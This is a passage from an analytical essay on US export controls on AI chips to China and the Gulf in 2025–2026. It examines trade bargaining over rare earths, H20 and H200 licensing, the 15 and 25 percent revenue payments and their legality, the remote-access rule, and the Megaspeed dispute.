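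According to Bloomberg's report, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, the largest projects would provide both security assurances and investment, whereas Reuters wrote that officials were considering investment *or* security guarantees. If buyers could offer security measures alone, the investment provision would look more like an invitation than a condition of the licence. Saif Khan worked on national security in the Biden administration, whose rule the draft would replace. He told Reuters that the draft could help against diversion, but that its breadth raised concerns that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

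Tom's Hardware's suggestion that buyers might have to pay twice as much probably overstates the burden. It was based on Washington reportedly requiring the Emirates to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. The draft reportedly did not specify that ratio, and an investor in an American data centre owns something that can earn money. The cost would be whatever the company lost by building in the United States instead of where it preferred.

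The Commerce Department confirmed on 5 March that it was discussing new rules. It denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but it did not reject the idea of tying chips to investment. According to CNA's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the department praised its agreements in the Middle East and said that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had both agreed to invest in the United States.

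Later in March the draft disappeared from the public list of the office reviewing it, and Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that no explanation was given. An American official told Reuters that it was only ever an early draft. It is therefore weak evidence of what the government as a whole wanted, but it does show that some officials were ready to make investment a condition in a general rule. After the withdrawal, they could still ask for investment as a condition of individual licences.

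## Chip controls in trade bargaining with China

The chip controls entered the trade talks with China in the spring of 2025. President Trump announced steep new tariffs on 2 April. Two days later China began to require export licences for several rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines most of the world's supply. Its government said the licences protected national security, and the magnets have military uses. But CSIS reports that the licence requirement covered exports to every country and slowed them immediately, so European carmakers waited for licences along with American arms manufacturers. The timing suggests that China was responding to the tariffs more than to a new worry about weapons.

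### The H20 licence requirement

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the thresholds BIS set in 2023. The H20's TPP is 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory is slightly faster than the H100's. A chip running a finished model often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was much better at answering users' questions than at training new models. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of Chinese customers using the chips in a supercomputer or diverting them to one. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders.

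The requirement meets the test of fit fairly well, because it applied to a chip that was valuable for AI. It is less clear whether it meets the test of constancy. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled leading American ones, which gave officials a new reason to review the chips it could still buy lawfully. But the government imposed the requirement by letter, without a public rule, in the same week that American tariffs on Chinese goods passed 100 percent.

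In mid-July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the H20 was part of the trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. Both had an interest in showing that the United States had received something in return, because members of Congress objected to the sales. Their remarks are still good evidence under the exchange test, and CSIS also lists licensed H20 sales among the terms of the June truce.

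Lutnick also gave a reason unrelated to magnets. He said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This promotion argument could serve security if the sales slowed Huawei. But it applied equally in April, so it is a better reason for never restricting the H20 than for reversing the decision after three months. The April requirement may well have been an ordinary security decision made in a hurry. Its reversal meets the definition of mission creep, because officials presented it as part of a trade deal and never explained why the supercomputer risk had become acceptable. In August they also asked for 15 percent of the sales revenue.

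### Design software, ethane and the June truce

Between the H20's ban and its return, the two governments imposed another round of restrictions on each other. In mid-May BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export law. According to CSIS, China then stopped exporting rare earths entirely. The US government responded with its letters on chip-design software and ethane. It also suspended licences that exporters of machine tools and aviation equipment had obtained through the normal review, although those exporters had done nothing wrong.

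One ethane exporter, Enterprise Products, told investors that BIS had cited a risk of military use in China. That rationale is hard to believe because ethane is a raw material for plastics, and especially because the government dropped the requirement within weeks. The ethane control seems to have been leverage from the start, with security as a pretext, rather than a case of mission creep.

Design software is a more plausible target for controls, because nobody can design an advanced chip without it and a few companies supply most of it. But the restriction covered Chinese customers in general, including those designing simple chips for washing machines. It also fails the exchange test, because China's promise to issue rare-earth licences did not make the software any less useful to a Chinese weapons designer.

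China made that promise as part of the truce agreed in London in June. In return, the United States agreed to lift its new controls and, according to CSIS, at least implicitly committed to holding back further export controls on China. If CSIS is right, the United States was also bargaining with controls it had not yet written and whose security value it could not yet know. Outsiders cannot check an implicit commitment, but BIS's conduct after the next truce is consistent with one.

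### The affiliates rule and Busan

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any foreign firm at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) gives BIS's reason, which was that restricted companies had been able to keep operating through legally separate affiliates. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, the rule covered the firm and applied the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. An exporter that knew of a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake had to find out or apply for a licence.

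The rule fits its purpose well, because a listed company could otherwise avoid most of the restrictions by buying through a new subsidiary. The Treasury already used a similar ownership test for financial sanctions.

China replied on 9 October with rare-earth controls that borrowed from American law, including a 50 percent ownership rule. China also claimed authority over foreign goods containing its rare earths, much as the United States does for chips under the foreign direct product rule. A German factory that put Chinese magnets in its motors could have needed Beijing's permission to sell the motors in the United States.

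At Busan on 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its October restrictions on rare earths. The deal fails the exchange test, even though American arms manufacturers need the magnets too. The case for the affiliates rule would have been just as strong if China had never restricted rare earths, and a steady supply of magnets does not stop a listed company from buying through a subsidiary. The rule also fails on constancy, since BIS suspended it six weeks after issuing it, with the loophole still open.

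The truce affected more than the affiliates rule. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the United States had "effectively" paused every export control action that could be seen to affect China. But BIS still loosened controls. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 to case-by-case review, and the government put a 25 percent tariff on the chip.

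### When the year ran out

The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 24 September, Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce to 10 January 2027. BIS, which has legal authority over the rule, had not yet published anything. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then changed the end date to match. It cites the agency's powers under ECRA but does not discuss whether listed companies are still buying through subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) also found no substantive reason for the extension, and notes that BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before deciding.

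China's other concession was a temporary suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in chips, infrared optics and ammunition, and China had banned the exports in December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but three days earlier Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that it would run to 27 January 2027. Chinese officials therefore have 17 days after the American deadline to see whether BIS has revived the affiliates rule before they decide whether to restore the ban.

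### The Megaspeed investigation

Trade bargaining can also affect a control if officials delay enforcing it, and the dispute over Megaspeed raised suspicion that they had. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power and buys chips from Nvidia. US authorities have investigated whether it helped Chinese companies get advanced Nvidia chips illegally, which it denies. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, though those parties have not publicly confirmed this. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said his ministry had received no evidence against Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, while police in Singapore said they were still investigating.

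IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, citing Axios, reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick since autumn 2025 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. People familiar with the discussions said he resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions. In May 2026, before Trump's trip to Beijing, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly sent Lutnick a memorandum on the security concerns. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) then reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the company in the White House Situation Room. The Commerce Department said the conversation never happened.

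Two days later Bessent himself made the dispute public, saying on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured the listing for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). He added that Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. This seems to conflict with the January rule, because the H200 is an improved H100.

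Trump then gave the most direct evidence for the constancy test. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because without a delay "you could have a blow-up with China" (Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*). But he was defending his commerce secretary, and he said only "might", so there could be other explanations. Commerce may have thought the evidence too weak, and The Korea Times describes scrutiny of Lutnick's reportedly close relationship with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. If Trump's explanation is right, though, officials left a suspected diverter off the list to protect trade relations with China. Such a delay wouldn't appear in any published rule, and it is difficult to detect from outside because the agency can always say it is still reviewing the case.

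### The rule on remote access

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were getting a growing share of their computing power without importing chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal. BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

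BIS meant its November 2026 rule to close this route. Its limit of 12 million TPP is less than half of what one buyer could have received each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If a data centre refuses to give a chip supplier enough information to check its customers, the supplier must assume a violation.

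WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content to users. The online retailer in the 2022 example, which wanted a thousand Nvidia chips, could therefore still rent them in Malaysia if its supplier reported the arrangement. The exception distinguishes a harmless use from a dangerous one, which the 2022 controls on shipments to China mostly did not try to do.

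The licence requirement for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil fits the risk less closely. BIS said these countries presented a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The growth in imports and the Megaspeed case make this plausible for the first four. But buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month. If a Singaporean cloud company and an American one both wanted 500 H200s for neighbouring buildings in Johor, Malaysia, and neither had Chinese customers, only the Singaporean company would need a licence. BIS can more easily punish an American company that breaks the rules, which is a security reason for the difference, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

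The constancy test is harder to apply because BIS maintains that much of this was already illegal. Since October 2023 its rules have barred exporting advanced chips to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China, and BIS now says this covered chips used to serve such a company remotely. If that is right, officials left a prohibition largely unenforced while the trade grew towards a quarter of China's computing power. Otherwise, the rule is a new control that arrived about three years after the problem began. In either case the policy changed long after the risk emerged, and the pause that followed Busan is one plausible reason.

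### Why it came out in November

BIS released the rule as Trump left for Shenzhen, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met President Xi there. Trump had often made technology threats before such meetings. BIS described the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had also announced the extension of the trade truce. The terms also leave room for bargaining, because the truce ends five weeks before existing data centres need licences.

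Other evidence suggests that officials wrote the rule for security. They had begun work on it well before Shenzhen, as The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August. The departments that wanted the rule were mostly the ones that wanted to list Megaspeed. They had spent months arguing against restraint, so the rule makes little sense as a negotiating tactic. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, saw it as a security measure too, and praised the government for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). But he also said it would protect the American lead in AI, so his support does not show which of the 2022 goals the rule serves.

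Trump's remarks suggest that the rule was not a planned threat. Asked about the divisions in his administration on the day the rule appeared, he said in effect that it was unwise to insult China just before arriving, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If he had ordered the rule as leverage, he would more likely have boasted about it.

Domestic politics best explains the rule's date. Huang had resigned four days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)). The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote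 Access Rule* suggests the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. This would explain why the rule, in preparation since the summer, came out that week, but not why officials had wanted it.

BIS's odd description of its own rule also suggests that the rule was not a coordinated threat, since a government preparing such a threat would not usually publish a statement implying that one of its departments disagreed with it. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called the agency's attempt to distance itself from the rule unprecedented and said it might show a breakdown in coordination between departments, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*.

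Officials could still trade the rule away later. The affiliates rule also began with a sound security reason, and the government bargained it away within weeks.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The meeting produced no announced deal on chips. According to the Chinese account, reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and cooperate more on AI and drug controls. Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account, and that the White House had not published its own account by the following day.

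Two days before the meeting, China's commerce ministry had said it was strongly dissatisfied with the new rule and threatened countermeasures. Its first significant decision after the meeting was to extend the suspension of the minerals ban. The extension does not show that the United States promised anything in return. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing attributed the new curbs to divisions within the administration. If so, Chinese officials had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Trump and wait.

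Trump also told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, and a Blackwell chip will be just as useful to a weapons laboratory in 2029 as it is today.

### The argument for leverage

Supporters of using export controls as leverage can point out that China has chokepoints too. American factories could not quickly replace Chinese magnets, and by the spring of 2025 tariffs had provoked a shortage rather than ended one. Controls on chips and design software gave American negotiators something to offer that China wanted. Where controls had little security value, as with ethane, the negotiators gave up nothing important by lifting them.

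The leverage from chips may also shrink over time. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are making hardware a weaker point of control, and concludes that governments should also regulate access to models and cloud computing. But the same premise could equally support the United States lifting its restrictions while China will still make concessions in return.

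The export-control terms of the three agreements show what this approach achieved:

| Agreement | The United States gave | China gave |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | An end to the new controls on design software and ethane; H20 licences; perhaps restraint on new controls | Licences for rare-earth exports |
| Busan, October 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Suspension of the October rare-earth regime and the minerals ban |
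| Extension, September to November 2026 | Two more months without the affiliates rule | About two more months without the minerals ban |

The rare-earth licences were valuable because factories had been running short. But China had introduced its licensing in response to American tariffs, and its October regime in response to the affiliates rule. Apart from the 2024 minerals ban, the concessions in the right-hand column mostly undid measures that China had taken during the dispute. Defenders can fairly reply that the tariffs had other aims, and that American negotiators had to respond once China had cut off supplies. This justifies looking for leverage in May 2025 better than it justifies the earlier decisions that led to the cutoff.

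The concessions were also temporary and left American supply chains exposed. In January 2026 China imposed export controls on Japan, which processes rare earths and specialty metals for American defence, car and chip companies. CSIS calculates that in the first two months Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent and rare-earth shipments by 78 percent.

The United States lost little by giving up its ethane controls and most of its software controls. Restricting the H20 had some security value, though allowing its sale may have helped China less than American officials assumed, since Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying it. The United States probably lost the most by holding back new controls. If this delayed the remote-access rule by even a year, Chinese developers had an extra year to train models on rented chips that they could not lawfully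 buy.

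## Chip licences as revenue and industrial policy

American officials traded controls for concessions from China in the truces, and in August 2025 they also began to ask American companies to pay for permission to export. President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H20 in China, and AMD its comparable MI308, if each company gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. He had wanted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to "pay us as a country something", according to *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026).

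Treasury Secretary Bessent called the deal a "beta test" that could spread to other industries. According to Fortune (2025), he defended it on the grounds that these particular chips raised no security concerns. Trump similarly called the H20 "obsolete". But if the H20 posed no risk, BIS had no security reason to require a licence for it, and the government was charging for something it should have allowed anyway. If the chip did pose a risk, as officials had said in April, the payment did not reduce it. Law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the Chinese government would surely pay a little more for an important military advantage.

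One could reply to Somin that a charge raises the price of chips, so buyers take fewer of them, much as a tax on pollution reduces pollution without banning it. This would make sense if each chip did a small amount of harm and officials set the rate to match that harm, but they never claimed to have done so.

### From a revenue share to a tariff

The 15 percent deal had no clear legal form. Days after the announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that the White House was still working out its legality and mechanics. In December Trump offered similar terms for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and raised the government's share to 25 percent. This time officials found a way to collect the money, by combining the January 2026 licensing rule with an import tariff:

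1. Nvidia applies to BIS, which offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States.
2. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to the United States.
3. When they arrive, Nvidia pays a tariff of 25 percent of their value.
4. An American laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips perform as the application described.
5. Nvidia ships the chips to China.

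The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that this "effectively imposes a 25 percent export fee" (CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026)). Two details support that reading. The laboratory needs only a sample, so Nvidia could have sent a few chips to the United States for testing and shipped the rest directly from Taiwan. The proclamation that created the tariff, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), also rules out drawback, the refund that American importers can usually claim when they re-export goods. With drawback, Nvidia could have recovered most of the tariff when the chips left for China.

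The proclamation gives a different reason for the tariff. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and that its dependence on foreign factories threatened national security. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and public agencies. It therefore falls almost entirely on chips passing through the United States on their way to other countries, and taxing those does little to reduce that dependence.

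### What $1 billion of sales brings in

| On $1 billion of sales to China | 15 percent of revenue | 25 percent tariff |
|---|---|---|
| The government receives | $150 million | $250 million |
| The exporter keeps | $850 million | $750 million |
| Price rise that would leave the exporter no worse off | 17.6% | 33.3% |

The last column assumes that the exporter declares the full sale price at customs. If it declared $600 million for chips that it later sold for $1 billion, the tariff would bring in only $150 million.

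The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the first rate, 15 percent, could have yielded $1.1 billion in one quarter, based on the roughly $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia would have sold without the April ban. Under the second arrangement, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so the tariff could have brought in at most $600 million. That is more than BIS's annual budget but less than the federal government spends in an hour.

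These sums are too small to make the government depend on chip exports, but they could affect a decision. Suppose officials value the security harm from a $1 billion shipment at $300 million and the benefit to American industry at $200 million, so they should refuse the licence. If they add a $250 million payment to the benefits, the benefits appear to exceed the harm by $150 million, although the harm is the same. Much of that apparent gain is also an accounting mistake, because any part of the payment that comes out of Nvidia's profits is a transfer within the United States. The country gains only what Chinese buyers pay in higher prices. Tom's Hardware expected those buyers to bear the cost, while Nvidia has warned that it may not be able to pass on all or any of the 15 percent.

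Refusing a licence brings in no revenue, and the harm it prevents is hard to show to voters, whereas a president can announce a payment. The government also earns more from larger orders and more expensive chips, which usually give the buyer more computing power. The January rule's cap on sales to China limits the incentive to approve such sales, but BIS can change the cap.

The payments fail the exchange test, since money from Nvidia does not make a chip safer in Chinese hands. Officials also gave no new justification. In its rule, BIS explained why it loosened the controls but did not mention the 25 percent, and the proclamation discusses American dependence on imports. Trump was open about wanting the money, but he gave no public reason for using a security licence to raise it. The payments are therefore a clearer case of mission creep than most of the bargaining with China, where officials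 could at least point to the military need for rare earths.

### Are the payments legal?

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export licence application. The 15 percent deal closely matches what this prohibits, since the companies had to pay to get their licences. Defenders can say that Nvidia and AMD agreed to the deal. Somin answers that an agreement cannot give the executive a power it lacks; otherwise the government could demand extra taxes in return for police protection.

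The 25 percent tariff is harder to classify because the president imposed it under a different law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives arguments for both sides. Supporters can say that the tariff is not tied to export licences, because it might apply to a few chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to American-made chips sold to China. Opponents can reply that "in connection with" is broad enough to cover a charge imposed under another statute. No court appears to have interpreted the phrase. Dong, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that the government simply moved collection from the licensing office to customs.

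That other law is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that this includes charging fees. In February 2026 it ruled that another statute did not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does. The dispute is therefore over whether this tariff adjusts imports. Nvidia would have no reason to import these chips if BIS did not require it, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The timing also weakens the government's case, because Trump announced the 25 percent about two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that is meant to justify it. In the government's favour, courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232,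 and the tariff does give companies a small reason to make chips in the United States.

The Constitution's Export Clause, which Congress cannot override, forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied it to charges that burden exports indirectly, such as a tax on insurance for export shipments. In 1998, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*, the Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports. A user fee is lawful if it roughly matches the cost of a government service, but a percentage of the goods' value rarely does, and the administration doesn't appear to have called the tariff a user fee. Some defenders of the 15 percent deal relied on a 1918 case that allowed the government to tax income from exports. That case concerned a general tax that treated export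 income like any other income, while the deal applied only to two companies' sales to one country.

The Export Clause may have been a weaker objection to the H20 arrangement than to the H200 one. H20s could be shipped from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause covers such shipments. Routing the H200s through the United States let officials tax them as imports, but it also gave opponents a much stronger argument that the government was taxing goods "exported from any State".

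The objections look stronger than the answers, because the government's case for the tariff relies heavily on chips that may not exist, such as H200s that are taxed on import and then stay in the country, or H200s made in America for China. But Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) suggested that even the 15 percent deal might survive in court, and judges may hesitate to interfere in national security.

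### Who could sue

A court can rule on the arrangement only if someone with standing sues, meaning someone who has been injured by it and whom a ruling would help. Nvidia and AMD pay the money, but they have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licences.

Dong lists other possible plaintiffs, including companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, American customers who might wait longer for chips, and cloud providers that could lose Chinese customers. California might also sue, because a payment that lowers Nvidia's income lowers the state tax on it. Her argument relies on Trump's statements that the licences depended on the payments. Without that link, if a court struck down the payment, BIS could issue the same licences free of charge, and a rival of Nvidia's Chinese customers would be no better off.

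Although ECRA shields most BIS decisions from court review, Dong argues that judges can still act when an agency breaks a clear and specific prohibition, and that the ban on fees is one. She says earlier challengers to BIS lost because they could not point to such a prohibition.

In the main lawsuit so far, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware court in January 2026, claiming that ECRA prohibits the payments. They asked for access to company records but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing challenges the arrangement, Congress may in practice decide whether it continues.

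### Market share as a form of security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified H200 sales as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Kessler, the BIS under secretary, said in a press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, put it more bluntly: "Winning the AI race = market share." On this view, an export that helps an American company also protects the country, even if the buyer is Chinese.

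The argument has two main parts. The first is that developers who write software with Nvidia's CUDA programming tools find it expensive to switch to other chips, so if Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, fewer of them will help Huawei improve its alternatives. The second concerns research income. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. It noted that Huawei had moved production of its Ascend chips from TSMC to mainland China after American restrictions, and had an improved version by 2022. Huang made the same case in April 2026, when he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to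 China after Huang's exit* (2026).

ITIF does support restrictions on chipmaking machines, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It also calls the H20 comparable to the H100, which is true of the H20's memory but not its processing performance.

*Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (Hiscott, 2025) argues that selling chips abroad doesn't tie buyers to American AI models, because Nvidia chips run Chinese models just as readily. Supporters of exports often compare AI with 5G, where countries that bought Huawei's equipment also had to use its software. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, and Alibaba's Qwen models later overtook Meta's as the most popular open models. Chip sales therefore brought Nvidia customers but also created competitors for American AI developers.

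Hiscott also doubts that Huawei could soon replace American suppliers abroad. Huawei was expected to make about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, too few to meet China's own demand, and its published plans included no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. She suggests renting out computing power in American data centres, which would provide steady income and let operators check customers.

The figure of 100 models in 103 can support either side. It shows that dependence on American hardware did not hold back Chinese models, but also that China still relied on a supplier the United States could cut off. That dependence is useful to Washington only if it is willing to cut off supply, and each time it does, Chinese buyers have more reason to find other suppliers. The government therefore cannot count on both steady sales and a credible threat to stop them.

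The argument that chipmakers need Chinese sales to fund research has weakened as demand elsewhere has grown. In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, and licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of that revenue (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). China might have bought more without restrictions, but Nvidia's profits are large enough to pay for its next chip without Chinese customers. The argument may be stronger for smaller chip designers.

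### The exports programme and the GAIN AI Act

The administration also promotes exports directly through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign customers and seek government support, including finance. The programme is not mission creep in itself, because it openly promotes American industry and companies must still follow export control rules. But it gives the Commerce Department a stake in sales that BIS, one of its own agencies, may need to refuse.

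Even Dean Ball, the main staff author of the order, warned that the United States might subsidise data centres abroad and then discover that customers were using them for "models from China or elsewhere". He proposed that American model developers help build and run the centres, but Hiscott found that most of the deals announced by late 2025 were simple hardware sales.

The GAIN AI Act would have used export controls to help another group of American companies, the buyers of AI chips, by giving them first claim on chips before companies could sell them to China. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in 2025, but Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got it removed. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland reports that Banks confronted Huang about it at a hearing in December 2026. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million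 and hired dozens of lobbyists against the bill, and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang, who had just told the senators that the best chips should go to American companies, said he did not remember the comment or know the bill's details.

The bill could have improved security by leaving fewer chips for China. But its test was whether an American buyer wanted the chip, so it would have hindered a dangerous Chinese buyer only while American buyers were waiting. Those who wanted to keep chips at home and those who wanted to win market share abroad both appealed to American leadership in AI to support their positions.

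BIS's January 2026 rule contains a milder version of the bill's idea. Its conditions protect American orders and cap sales to China at half of sales to American customers. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau could have received 200,000. The cap helps to preserve a national lead, one of the goals officials described in 2022, but does little to show whether a particular buyer will help the Chinese armed forces.

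American buyers may not have needed much protection. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips use different manufacturing processes, so making one does not reduce supply of the other. Dong thinks that H200s could displace newer chips at TSMC. Howell's account is more detailed for Vera Rubin, but Blackwell chips, the generation in between, use a process much closer to the H200's. Howell also objects that the government has used chip controls to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade, and he opposes letting it direct Nvidia's production too.

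### How H200 sales went

The United States released the chips before China was willing to accept them. In January 2026, according to Howell, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering them. The government later let a few companies import some, while encouraging them to use domestic chips. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia over fears that someone could track H20s or switch them off remotely.

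BIS had issued the first licence for China by mid-March. Two senior Democrats who reviewed it, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, warned that it endangered national security (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026)). The United States later approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Citing Reuters, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That is roughly 158 million TPP per company, 13 times the level above which a data centre abroad now needs a licence to serve Chinese customers.

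Another 600,000 or so H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, about six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the October quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales earlier or not yet recorded them, or the number may be too high. If the chips followed the required route, Nvidia had already paid the tariff on them, whether or not they ever reached a Chinese data centre.

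China's refusal counts against the dependence argument, because a seller cannot keep a customer dependent if the customer's government blocks the purchase. Supporters of exports can answer that Beijing learned not to rely on Nvidia from years of American restrictions, and that steady sales from the start might have kept China dependent. Nobody can test that now, but the Chinese government was already spending heavily on its own chip industry years before October 2022.

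On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to China, but gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had issued its remote-access rule the previous day, so Nvidia may have wanted to reassure regulators. It also had little business left to lose, since China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia's decision, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Huang returned as chief executive after 11 days, with Trump's help, but in early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Unless shipments resume, the 25 percent tariff will bring in almost nothing.

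## The Gulf chip deals

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were asking for many more chips than Washington would license, while the Chinese government was turning away chips that Washington had agreed to sell. Both Gulf countries have cheap energy, large state investment funds and plans to become centres of AI. They also do a lot of business with China, and American officials restricted sales to the Gulf because they feared that the chips would end up in China.

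### The 2023 licence requirement

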